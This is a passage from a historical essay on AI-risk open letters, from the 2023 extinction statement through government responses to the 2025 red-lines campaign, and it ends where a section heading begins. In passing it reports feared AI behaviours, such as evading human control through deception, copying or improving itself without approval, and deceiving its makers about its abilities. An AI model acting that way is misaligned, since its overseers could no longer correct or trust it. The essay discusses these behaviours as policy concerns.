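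In early 2024, Rossi and LeCun were still arguing with FLI, on a panel in Cannes. According to ITPro Today's *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*, Rossi objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because a weapon is one specific use of a technology, while AI has many uses, and LeCun agreed. By 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had turned their objection into a broader theory. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarizes their view that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, whose effects may be large without threatening humanity's existence.

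## The one-sentence statement on extinction, May 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of ..." The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had backed the pause.

### How the statement came about

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he "initiated" the statement and CAIS wrote the text. He had gone to Montreal a decade earlier to study under Yoshua Bengio, already worried about extinction and hoping the experts had good reasons not to be. He found that hardly anyone had thought about it. He told the committee that for most of his time in the field, the subject was taboo and researchers feared for their careers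 if they raised it.

In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls a long argument on his research group's mailing list about the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research letter. Bengio thought the fears in the press came from people reading "too much science fiction". Krueger replied that the institute's research priorities lacked urgency, and guessed it had toned them down to win wider support. The 2023 statement, which Bengio signed, also needed wide support, but CAIS kept the most alarming claim and left out almost everything else.

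Some weeks before the statement appeared, Krueger (2023) asked in *Facing AI Extinction* why more experts were not speaking up. The White House press secretary had just laughed when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone.

CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the sentence then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. This order probably helped, since employees who would not have signed alone had less to fear once Hinton had signed.

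CAIS wanted to make fears of extinction from AI easier to voice and to show how widely experts shared them. Hendrycks told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that CAIS timed the statement's release for a meeting in Sweden where American and European officials were due to discuss regulating AI.

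### Who signed and who did not

More than 350 people had signed the statement by the first day, and the TIME article *Dan Hendrycks* later put the number above 500. The signatories included Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz and chief technology officer Kevin Scott of Microsoft. In April, Horvitz had also signed the AAAI leaders' letter, which did not mention extinction.

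The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists according to a press release from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and researchers who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, and CAIS counted signatories from more than two dozen countries. Those from outside the field included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the philosopher Peter Singer, the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane and the singer Grimes.

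Yann LeCun, who had argued against the pause in April, did not sign, and neither did anyone else in Meta's leadership. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk did not sign either, and readers of CAIS's launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, could not tell whether anyone had asked him to.

### What the wording commits a signatory to

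Mitigating a risk means reducing its likelihood or severity, without necessarily eliminating it. A company that trains a larger model and hires more safety researchers can claim to be mitigating the risk, and so can a campaigner who wants that company to stop. If CAIS had written "preventing", some of the executives might have found it harder to sign while continuing to develop AI.

"Extinction" is much less flexible. It excludes a permanent loss of control that people survive, as well as unemployment, surveillance and fraud. But the signatories spoke only of a risk of extinction, without saying how large it was. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand over the next century could sign alongside someone who expected extinction within ten years.

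The statement also did not explain how AI might kill everyone. The philosopher Seth Lazar and two co-authors thought "from AI" suggested a machine acting on its own, and they objected that people who misuse AI are likely to do the same damage sooner. In an email to CBS that Bova reported in Entrepreneur, Hendrycks listed a wider range of causes: bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, misinformation, and a dependence on AI that would make shutting the systems down disruptive. Shortly before the release, CAIS had published a summary of Bengio's views, in which the main danger was a malicious person giving an AI harmful orders. The other dangers were a badly specified goal, harmful steps that an AI takes toward a harmless goal, and competitive pressure that favors selfish systems.

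The signatories called mitigating the risk of extinction "a" global priority, which left room for others. Krueger asked for more in his January 2026 essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, whose title echoes the 2023 sentence. "Global" suggests that governments should act together, but the signatories did not name a government or international body that should begin.

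The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is the vaguest part of the statement. "Alongside" could mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, that it deserves as much effort, or only that it belongs on the same list. CAIS used the strongest reading in the headline of its press release, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The reasons Hendrycks gave in the same release support a weaker reading, since neither requires the risks to be equal. He said that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to prepare for AI, and that countries had cooperated on nuclear risk and could do so again.

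Some people who knew older dangers such as nuclear war well objected to grouping AI with them. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who called the extinction claim "BS" and pointed to global warming and nuclear weapons as "real, existing risks".

CAIS left climate change out of the statement, and readers of its launch post argued about whether it should have. One thought AI had more in common with pandemics and nuclear weapons than with climate change, since fewer people control it and a disaster could come suddenly. Others thought the omission was tactical, because many people would refuse to rank AI with climate change. A reader who wanted climate change included made the best point, which was that the world prepares badly for pandemics and nuclear war, so giving AI the same attention would not be very reassuring.

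The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons and deserved as much effort as future pandemics get, which he called "a really low bar". The headlines surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". Krueger, who also signed, by contrast thinks extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, as Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*

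### Consensus wording against specific demands

Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list "dilutes the message". A long list also quickly reduces the number of people willing to sign.

Take an invented example. Organizers ask 1,000 experts to sign a text, and 800 accept its single claim about the danger. The organizers then add three demands, each of which 70 percent of the people still on board will accept. The first demand cuts the list from 800 to 560, the next cuts it to 392, and the last leaves about 274:

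800 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 274

Every demand had a comfortable majority, yet together they drove away two-thirds of the supporters. With 30 such demands, nobody would be left.

Real opinions overlap more than this. If everyone who accepted the first demand also accepted the other two, 560 people would sign, so organizers lose fewer signatures when their demands appeal to the same people. It also matters whose signatures they lose. A demand that costs a company money is most likely to drive away the company's own staff, whose names may matter more to the organizers than hundreds of others. The two texts of 2023 differed in roughly this way, as the extinction statement had far fewer signatures than the pause letter but included those of the people who could have ordered a pause.

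The organizers give up information about which measures the signatories support. A minister who reads the list of 274 knows that 274 experts want the same three measures. The list of 800 doesn't show whether any particular measure has the support of all 800 or of none, and half of them may want a ban that the other half would oppose.

The signatories disagreed about policy. Altman favored government licenses for developers of the largest models, and a week before the statement he and two colleagues had proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Krueger told the Canadian committee that countries should slow or pause AI development, and that one way to do it would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He had spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, but has since called many of the methods in that kind of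 work "silly". Schneier wanted people to worry more about the harm AI was already doing. He ended his post by resolving not to sign group statements again.

DW pointed out that the signatories had not said what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do it. A critic in Undark asked what acting on the statement would involve, and predicted vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to sympathetic computer science labs.

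The statement contained no policy proposals, but the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) backed some in its newsletter the following week. They came from the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of warnings about distant risks. One would make developers liable for harm their systems cause, and another would let people override an AI's decisions. CAIS could support these measures in its own name without asking signatories such as Altman or Schneier to agree. An organization can gather signatures with a short statement, then publish a longer program for officials who ask what to do.

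The objection that the statement is vague still applies to the signatories themselves. In 1974, Paul Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to put off two types of experiment, so it was clear what refusing would mean. The 2023 statement asked for no specific action, so nobody could refuse to comply with it or break a promise by ignoring it. Officials soon quoted it, which was easy because it committed them to nothing specific.

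### The charge that fear was good for business

Brian Merchant, a columnist for the Los Angeles Times, had made the marketing argument about Altman in March, writing that "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy." Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the line when the statement came out. The argument is that a product that might be powerful enough to end humanity must also be powerful enough to write a customer's reports. The Undark critic thought that researchers gained in the same way, since the public would conclude that their work was important.

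A separate charge was regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own industry to suit themselves. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation, and the Los Angeles Times compared those calls to Facebook's old approach of asking for rules and then getting "a seat at the table" when lawmakers wrote them. Licensing, for example, could favor large companies because they can easily afford the lawyers and paperwork, while new competitors may not be able to. Lazar and his co-authors thought that the rules proposed by industry leaders would "further cement their power".

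Kantrowitz also complained that CAIS's funding was opaque, and CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about it. Six weeks after the statement, Hendrycks became safety adviser to Musk's xAI, which gave suspicious readers another reason for their suspicion.

The usual reply is that most signatories were academics, who do not profit from keeping start-ups out of the market. Brauner and Chan write in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than 100 of the signatories were AI professors. A commenter on the launch post answered that professors could have their own motive, because signing a warning about extinction lets them avoid doing anything about the harms they contribute to now. That may be true of some, but it is a poor explanation of Hinton, who gave up his job at Google before he signed.

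The journalist Natasha Lomas, quoted in Salon, thought it telling that the statement urged policymakers to work on reducing risk rather than asking for a pause, which "would risk freezing OpenAI's lead". Her point helps explain why Altman could sign, but it doesn't show that he was insincere, because people who believe a warning also prefer the version that does the least harm to their own interests.

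A warning can also be both sincere and good for sales, so proof that fear attracted customers would not make the fear false. The same argument came up again in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw this as either a communications disaster or calculated "fear marketing" before the company's initial public offering. Because the post could be read either way, readers would need evidence beyond its wording to judge the motive.

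### What the signing companies did about regulation

The companies' later lobbying is better evidence of why they signed. If they wanted favorable rules, we would expect them to have supported rules that hurt competitors and resisted rules that would bind themselves.

Altman's behavior in the weeks before the statement partly fits. After asking the US Senate for regulation, he went to Europe and said that OpenAI would stop operating there if the EU's planned AI law went too far. CIO Dive reported that he reversed course two days later. A person who truly fears extinction may still object to a particular law, but the episode suggests that Altman supported the general idea of regulation more than specific rules.

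OpenAI's later position on open-weight models doesn't fit the charge well. Anyone can download and run these models, so they are cheap competition for companies that sell access to their own. A company using the fear of extinction to shut out competitors would be expected to want the government to restrict open-weight models as unsafe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI did the opposite by joining a Microsoft-led letter signed by 235 companies. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent the United States from limiting such models because of safety concerns. Signing it is hardly evidence of great caution either, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

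Anthropic, by contrast, warned in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing most of the code merged into its codebase and that the world lacked the tools to slow this acceleration deliberately, according to Fortune (2026). The next month Amodei signed the employees' request for such tools, as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported. International limits would restrict Anthropic's main business, which a marketing campaign would not require, although a cynic could say they would suit a company near the front by also holding back everyone behind it. Signing did not require Amodei to slow down, because the request was only for the means to do so.

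The companies whose leaders signed in 2023 have not followed a shared plan. Regulatory capture explains Altman's conduct in May 2023 better than it explains what either company did in 2026. These are only a few episodes, and none shows what an executive privately believed when signing.

### Whether extinction is the wrong priority

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the fullest case against the statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that avoiding extinction from AI was not urgent, though they did not deny that a future AI might wipe out humanity. Runaway AI, they wrote, would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, and they believed most signatories agreed. They argued that existing AI was already doing harm and would worsen inequality,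 and that powerful people could use it to take away others' freedom. They also doubted that anyone would handle the dangers of future AI well after failing to deal with present ones.

They then argued that signatories who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should be shutting down data centers and handing them over to governments. The rest, they said, should admit that other problems were more pressing, including the ongoing pandemic and a war that had made nuclear attack an imminent threat.

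The challenge leaves out much of the middle ground. A signatory might expect the danger in 15 years and think that preparing for it will take about that long. Russell and colleagues had argued similarly for early research, comparing it to home insurance. An executive might also believe that shutting down alone would only give the lead to a rival, which is a convenient belief but compatible with being afraid. CAIS's newsletter likewise described AI development as a collective action problem.

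The claim about timing has also weakened. When Lazar and his colleagues wrote, chatbots could help programmers with short pieces of code. Three years later, Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's code, including code for building their successors. Krueger told the Canadian committee that he thought superintelligent AI was about five years away if nobody acted. Whether or not he is right, fewer people can now be confident that the problem is far off.

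A month after the statement, the journal Nature sided with the critics in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete for it, which brings AI companies investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". They also complained that doomsday talk let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

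The first of these arguments is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. Kantrowitz suspected that frightening people would bring regulation that would benefit the companies, while Nature's editors thought it would help the companies avoid regulation. Each effect may occur in some places, but critics can't use both to explain the same statement without saying which one they expect. The complaint about who gets heard is easier to support, since reporters covering the statement led with the chief executives and Turing Award winners.

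Defenders of the statement mostly replied that people can address both AI's current harms and the risk of extinction. In July, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly answered the editorial with *Nature and the Machines* (2023), which objected to pushing existential risk aside, or into the distant future, to focus on immediate harms. Brauner and Chan argued that work on AI's current problems could itself help to prevent extinction. CAIS gave legal liability as an example, because a developer who has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent both copyright infringement and the creation of a chemical weapon.

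This works for remedies that serve both purposes, but it does not help a government decide whether to spend its next million on fixing biased hiring software or on research into controlling superintelligence. Critics have kept returning to that choice. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Lajoie and Sridhar argued against focusing on a rogue superintelligence, though both work at Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepted that AI could pose extreme risks but put more urgent harms first, partly because researchers' resources were shrinking.

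Lazar and his co-authors also wanted people to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building "god-like" AI at all. The 2023 signatories had not raised that question, but the Future of Life Institute took it up in 2025, when it made strong public buy-in one of its two conditions for allowing superintelligence.

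## How governments and rival signatories responded, 2023 to 2024

Officials in Britain, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations responded to the two statements of 2023, often within days or weeks. Most took the warnings seriously in public while continuing policies they had already begun. Other scientists and technologists published rival letters, and some of the original signatories later made more specific proposals.

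### Three tests of influence

Three kinds of evidence could show that a statement influenced a policy:

- citation, where an official gives the statement as a reason for the policy;
- a match, where the policy follows soon after the statement and closely resembles what the signatories wanted;
- testimony, where someone involved in the decision says that the policy would otherwise have been different.

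Citations are the easiest evidence of a statement's influence on policy to find, but also the weakest, because politicians also quote experts to support decisions they have already made. A match between a policy and a statement is better evidence, unless officials were already working on the policy or something else, often ChatGPT in 2023, prompted both. Insiders can say directly whether a statement influenced a decision, but they can misremember or prefer a flattering account of how they reached it.

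### The European Parliament's answer to the pause letter

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act, including both of its lead negotiators, answered the pause letter with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). The members, from five political groups, shared some of the Future of Life Institute's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They said they agreed with its "core message", which they took to be the need for "significant political attention". This was a generous reading, since the letter's main request was a pause, which they did not support.

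The European Commission had proposed the AI Act to deal with particular high-risk uses. The twelve promised to add rules for foundation models, general-purpose models such as GPT-4 that developers can adapt to many tasks. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and President Biden to convene a global summit on governing very powerful AI.

The twelve lawmakers clearly cited the letter, but the evidence that it influenced them is weaker. EU governments had already added provisions on general-purpose AI to their draft of the law in December 2022. The twelve also wrote that the rapid improvement of powerful AI and the public's access to it had prompted them to reflect on their work. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two lead negotiators, came close to crediting the letter. According to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*, he called the demand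 for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that politicians needed to pay attention. The word "another" suggests that the letter added to existing pressure.

The final AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The pause letter may have helped strengthen these rules, but it did not start the work on them.

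### Rishi Sunak and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the British government promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI, which Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described as "keenly light touch". But on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The government had already committed £100 million to a taskforce whose work would include AI safety.

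Sunak first responded to the statement by saying he was "looking very carefully" at the risk of extinction, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. On 7 June his government announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn. A few days later he spoke about "extreme risks" alongside Demis Hassabis, who had signed the statement and was advising the government, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

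Sunak gave his fullest answer on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he quoted the statement in full, told people not to lose sleep over the risk, and said some experts thought it would never happen. But because so many of the biggest developers were warning of such risks, he said, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said he would propose an international panel of experts modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He declined to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

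This speech is the best evidence that the extinction statement influenced a government, because Sunak cited the warning as a reason to act and then announced what he was doing. His government had also announced the summit only eight days after the statement came out. However, the three executives he had met in May all signed it, so they may have persuaded him in person. The statement would then have given him something respectable to quote when he raised extinction in public, and helping people do that was one of the Center for AI Safety's aims.

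It is also hard to judge whether Sunak's policy matched the statement, because the signatories had not asked for a summit or an institute. The twelve members of the European Parliament had asked for a summit, and Bletchley was close to what they described. But they had wanted von der Leyen and Biden to convene it, and Sunak did not credit them in his speech. Many people were calling for similar things, so the close match could easily be a coincidence.

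The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, and New Zealand joined it a year later. The text, published by the UK Government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. It also refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but does not use the word "extinction". The governments resolved to study the risks together and develop their own policies, and they noted the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, but none promised to stop or limit any kind of AI development.

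On the second day, a smaller group backed cooperation on safety testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but not China. Governments also agreed to a version of Sunak's expert panel and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead its report. He had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, but he was one of the most cited scientists in the field, so he might well have been chosen even if he had signed neither.

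### Von der Leyen and Guterres

Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She used it in warning of "very real threats" from AI and said there was "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology responsibly.

Most of the policy she then described was older than the statement. She traced the AI Act to a promise in the 2019 political guidelines for her presidency. Her main new idea was an international body like the IPCC to study AI's risks and benefits. Sunak proposed something similar six weeks later. She also announced that AI start-ups could use Europe's supercomputers to train their models. This was nearly the opposite of what the pause letter had asked for, but the extinction statement was worded so broadly that someone could sign or quote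 it and still support the plan.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the statement stronger when he paraphrased it on 12 June. He told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories had said only that the two belonged among the world's priorities. The headline of Massoud (2023), *UN chief warns AI threat on par with nuclear war*, then attributed the comparison to Guterres himself.

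Guterres wanted people to take the warnings seriously, but he then made a point that critics of the statement had also made. At the launch of a policy paper on hate and lies online, he said that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*).

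In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the Security Council's first debate on AI, which Britain had convened. He said that AI's "creators themselves have warned" of catastrophic and existential risks, according to the Philippine News Agency's *UN holds first-ever talks on artificial intelligence*. He welcomed calls for a new UN body, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the IPCC. Altman and his colleagues had already suggested the atomic agency as a model, so the idea did not come from the extinction statement. Guterres could do less than a national government, and in October he set up an advisory body on AI.

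### Washington, from the Senate to the executive order

American officials were more reserved. When a reporter asked about the pause letter in March 2023, the White House press secretary would not say whether the administration wanted Congress to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. On 31 May a reporter at a White House briefing asked whether the National Security Council took the extinction statement seriously. The council's spokesman, John Kirby, answered that the administration had taken AI's promise and challenges seriously "since coming into office". He mentioned a recent meeting with company heads but said nothing about extinction.

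Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. He said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" (Los Angeles Times, *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'*, 2023). Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, testified at the same hearing. On 25 July the subcommittee heard from Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement. Signing may have made such invitations more likely, but senators would probably have wanted to hear from these people anyway. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety by the end of 2024.

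The administration's first big step was a set of voluntary commitments from seven companies on 21 July. According to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), the companies agreed to ensure their products were safe before release, and some commitments involved outside oversight. Talks with the industry had begun before the extinction statement. The White House's *Background press call on new artificial intelligence announcements* (2023) shows officials preparing in early May to meet four chief executives, and announcing that major developers would let outsiders evaluate their systems at a hackers' convention.

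The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Meta and Amazon alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Inflection. Meta's and Amazon's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, so a company's willingness to make promises to the president evidently did not depend on whether its leaders had publicly warned of extinction.

Biden went further on 30 October with an executive order, the text of which is in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It came closer than any other policy of 2023 to the pause letter's list of governance measures. The signatories had asked governments to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. Biden ordered companies to report on both, using two provisional thresholds:

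- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if developers trained it mainly on biological data;
- a computing cluster in one data center that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

A cluster at the second threshold, running at its full theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the general model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs take longer because they never use all of a cluster's capacity. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Biden had therefore set a measurable threshold, at about five times the estimate for GPT-4, which the pause letter had not done, but companies that crossed it only had to tell the government.

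The order also addresses loss of control, listing "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" as an example of a dangerous ability. Until the government had written its own testing standards, companies had to report any tests of whether a model could copy or spread itself. These provisions reflect fears very similar to those of many signatories. The order also covers watermarking, which the pause letter had recommended.

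Testimony from inside the White House, however, points to other causes. For *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) interviewed Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. Reed recalled that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and hearing how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The president thought the government had acted too late on social media. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it gave Biden "plenty more to worry about". Neither statement appears in their account. Biden had spent months meeting scientists, technology executives and civil rights groups, so signatories could have influenced the order through conversations with him or his staff. Ideas such as watermarking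 and tracking computing power also did not originate with the letter.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He could do this alone because Congress had never written the reporting requirements into law. Some tasks in a June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

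### Two rival letters

BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter in July 2023 to counter what it saw as excessive gloom. More than 1,300 people signed it, several times as many as had signed the extinction statement at its launch. They wrote that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a "transformative force for good" if people made the right decisions about developing and using it. They wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards, with a code of conduct, international cooperation and properly funded regulation.

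The BCS letter and the extinction statement contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. The BCS signatories said AI would bring benefits if people made good decisions about it, and most signatories of the extinction statement also thought good decisions could avert disaster. The two groups disagreed about what bad decisions might lead to. BCS flatly denied any risk of extinction, which is harder to defend than the claim that a risk exists, because even a small chance of extinction would make the denial wrong. BCS also stood to gain from the stricter professional standards it proposed, because it awards professional qualifications in computing, much as critics said the AI companies would gain from licensing.

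Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit. It had more than 70 signatories at first and later more than 1,800. They included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The signatories called for "openness, transparency, and broad access" and wrote that this "needs to be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety had earlier used the words "global priority" about extinction.

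Mozilla's signatories accepted that openly available models carry risks, but argued that proprietary models do too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight corporate control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They were objecting to a policy that some people had drawn from the extinction statement, not to the statement itself, so someone could have signed both. Their argument about scrutiny works best for flaws that outsiders can find and fix, and less well if a model can help someone make a weapon, because its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

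American policy soon moved in the direction Mozilla's signatories wanted. Biden's order, issued the day before Mozilla's statement, had asked for a study of openly available models, acknowledging "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as security risks. In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended monitoring the models without restricting them for the time being. Mozilla's statement came too late to have prompted the study, though it could have influenced the conclusion.

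### From warnings to proposals

Some signatories of the 2023 statements began to propose specific measures. In October 2023, Bengio and Russell met Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, at Ditchley Park in England for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants called on governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, and on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

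At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, take actions that unduly increase its power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its makers about its abilities. Geoffrey Hinton was among those who signed the statement. The participants recalled that cooperation during the Cold War had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe, and their meetings resembled the early Pugwash conferences. A third meeting, in Venice that September, addressed how to tell whether a developer had crossed a red line, which the Beijing proposal had left open. The participants asked countries to make emergency preparedness agreements, asked developers to demonstrate the safety of advanced systems, and called for research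 into verification methods.

In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 co-authors made a similar case in the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and repeated the request that a third of research budgets go to safety. They also wanted developers to be responsible for showing that their plans kept risks acceptable. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, limit what those systems could do on their own, and halt development if they showed worrying abilities.

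These demands were far more specific than the one-sentence statement, and far fewer people signed them. That fits the trade-off between detail and breadth of support, though the organizers were also inviting small groups of experts rather than collecting hundreds of names. The article appeared the day before a summit in Seoul at which 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises closely match what the article called for, but the companies must have negotiated them before it came out. A draft of the article had circulated in October 2023, and Anthropic had published a similar policy the month before.

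Employees of AI companies asked instead for permission to speak about the risks. On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories listed dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help, because those laws protect people who report crimes, and governments had not yet regulated many of the risks.

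They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk-related concerns;
- to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- to let staff voice such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

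The last of these was the hardest for a company to accept, since it would let an employee judge when the other channels had failed. The first was easier, and OpenAI had already made concessions on it. In May, after the news site Vox reported that departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise never to criticize the company, OpenAI said it would release most former employees from those agreements. It did so two weeks before the letter, so the credit belongs to the reporting and to the people who had refused to sign the agreements, including Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organizers.

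## The call to prohibit superintelligence, autumn 2025

In the autumn of 2025, campaigners published two appeals for governments to prohibit some kinds of AI. The first did not specify which kinds, while the second, organized by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who had signed Mozilla's statement in 2023, announced the first appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, which are uses or behaviors too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They wanted the agreement to be operating by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

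The organizers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Stuart Russell's research center at Berkeley. More than 200 people had signed by the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The list has since passed 300. It includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, signed as an organization.

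The organizers gave examples of possible red lines but endorsed none of them. One repeated the proposal scientists made in Beijing in 2024 to forbid AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Another would keep AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, a limit the United States and China had already agreed on in 2024. People who wanted only the second limit could sign alongside people who wanted both, which may explain why senior staff at AI companies felt able to join. Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he signed despite disagreeing with the letter's timescale and its account of current models.

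Fifteen months was very little time to reach an enforceable international agreement, and the organizers' own timetable was less ambitious than their demand. They suggested that by the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly might invite negotiations on a treaty, or a group of willing countries might begin them, but in either case the treaty would still have to be written.

### What FLI's signatories asked for

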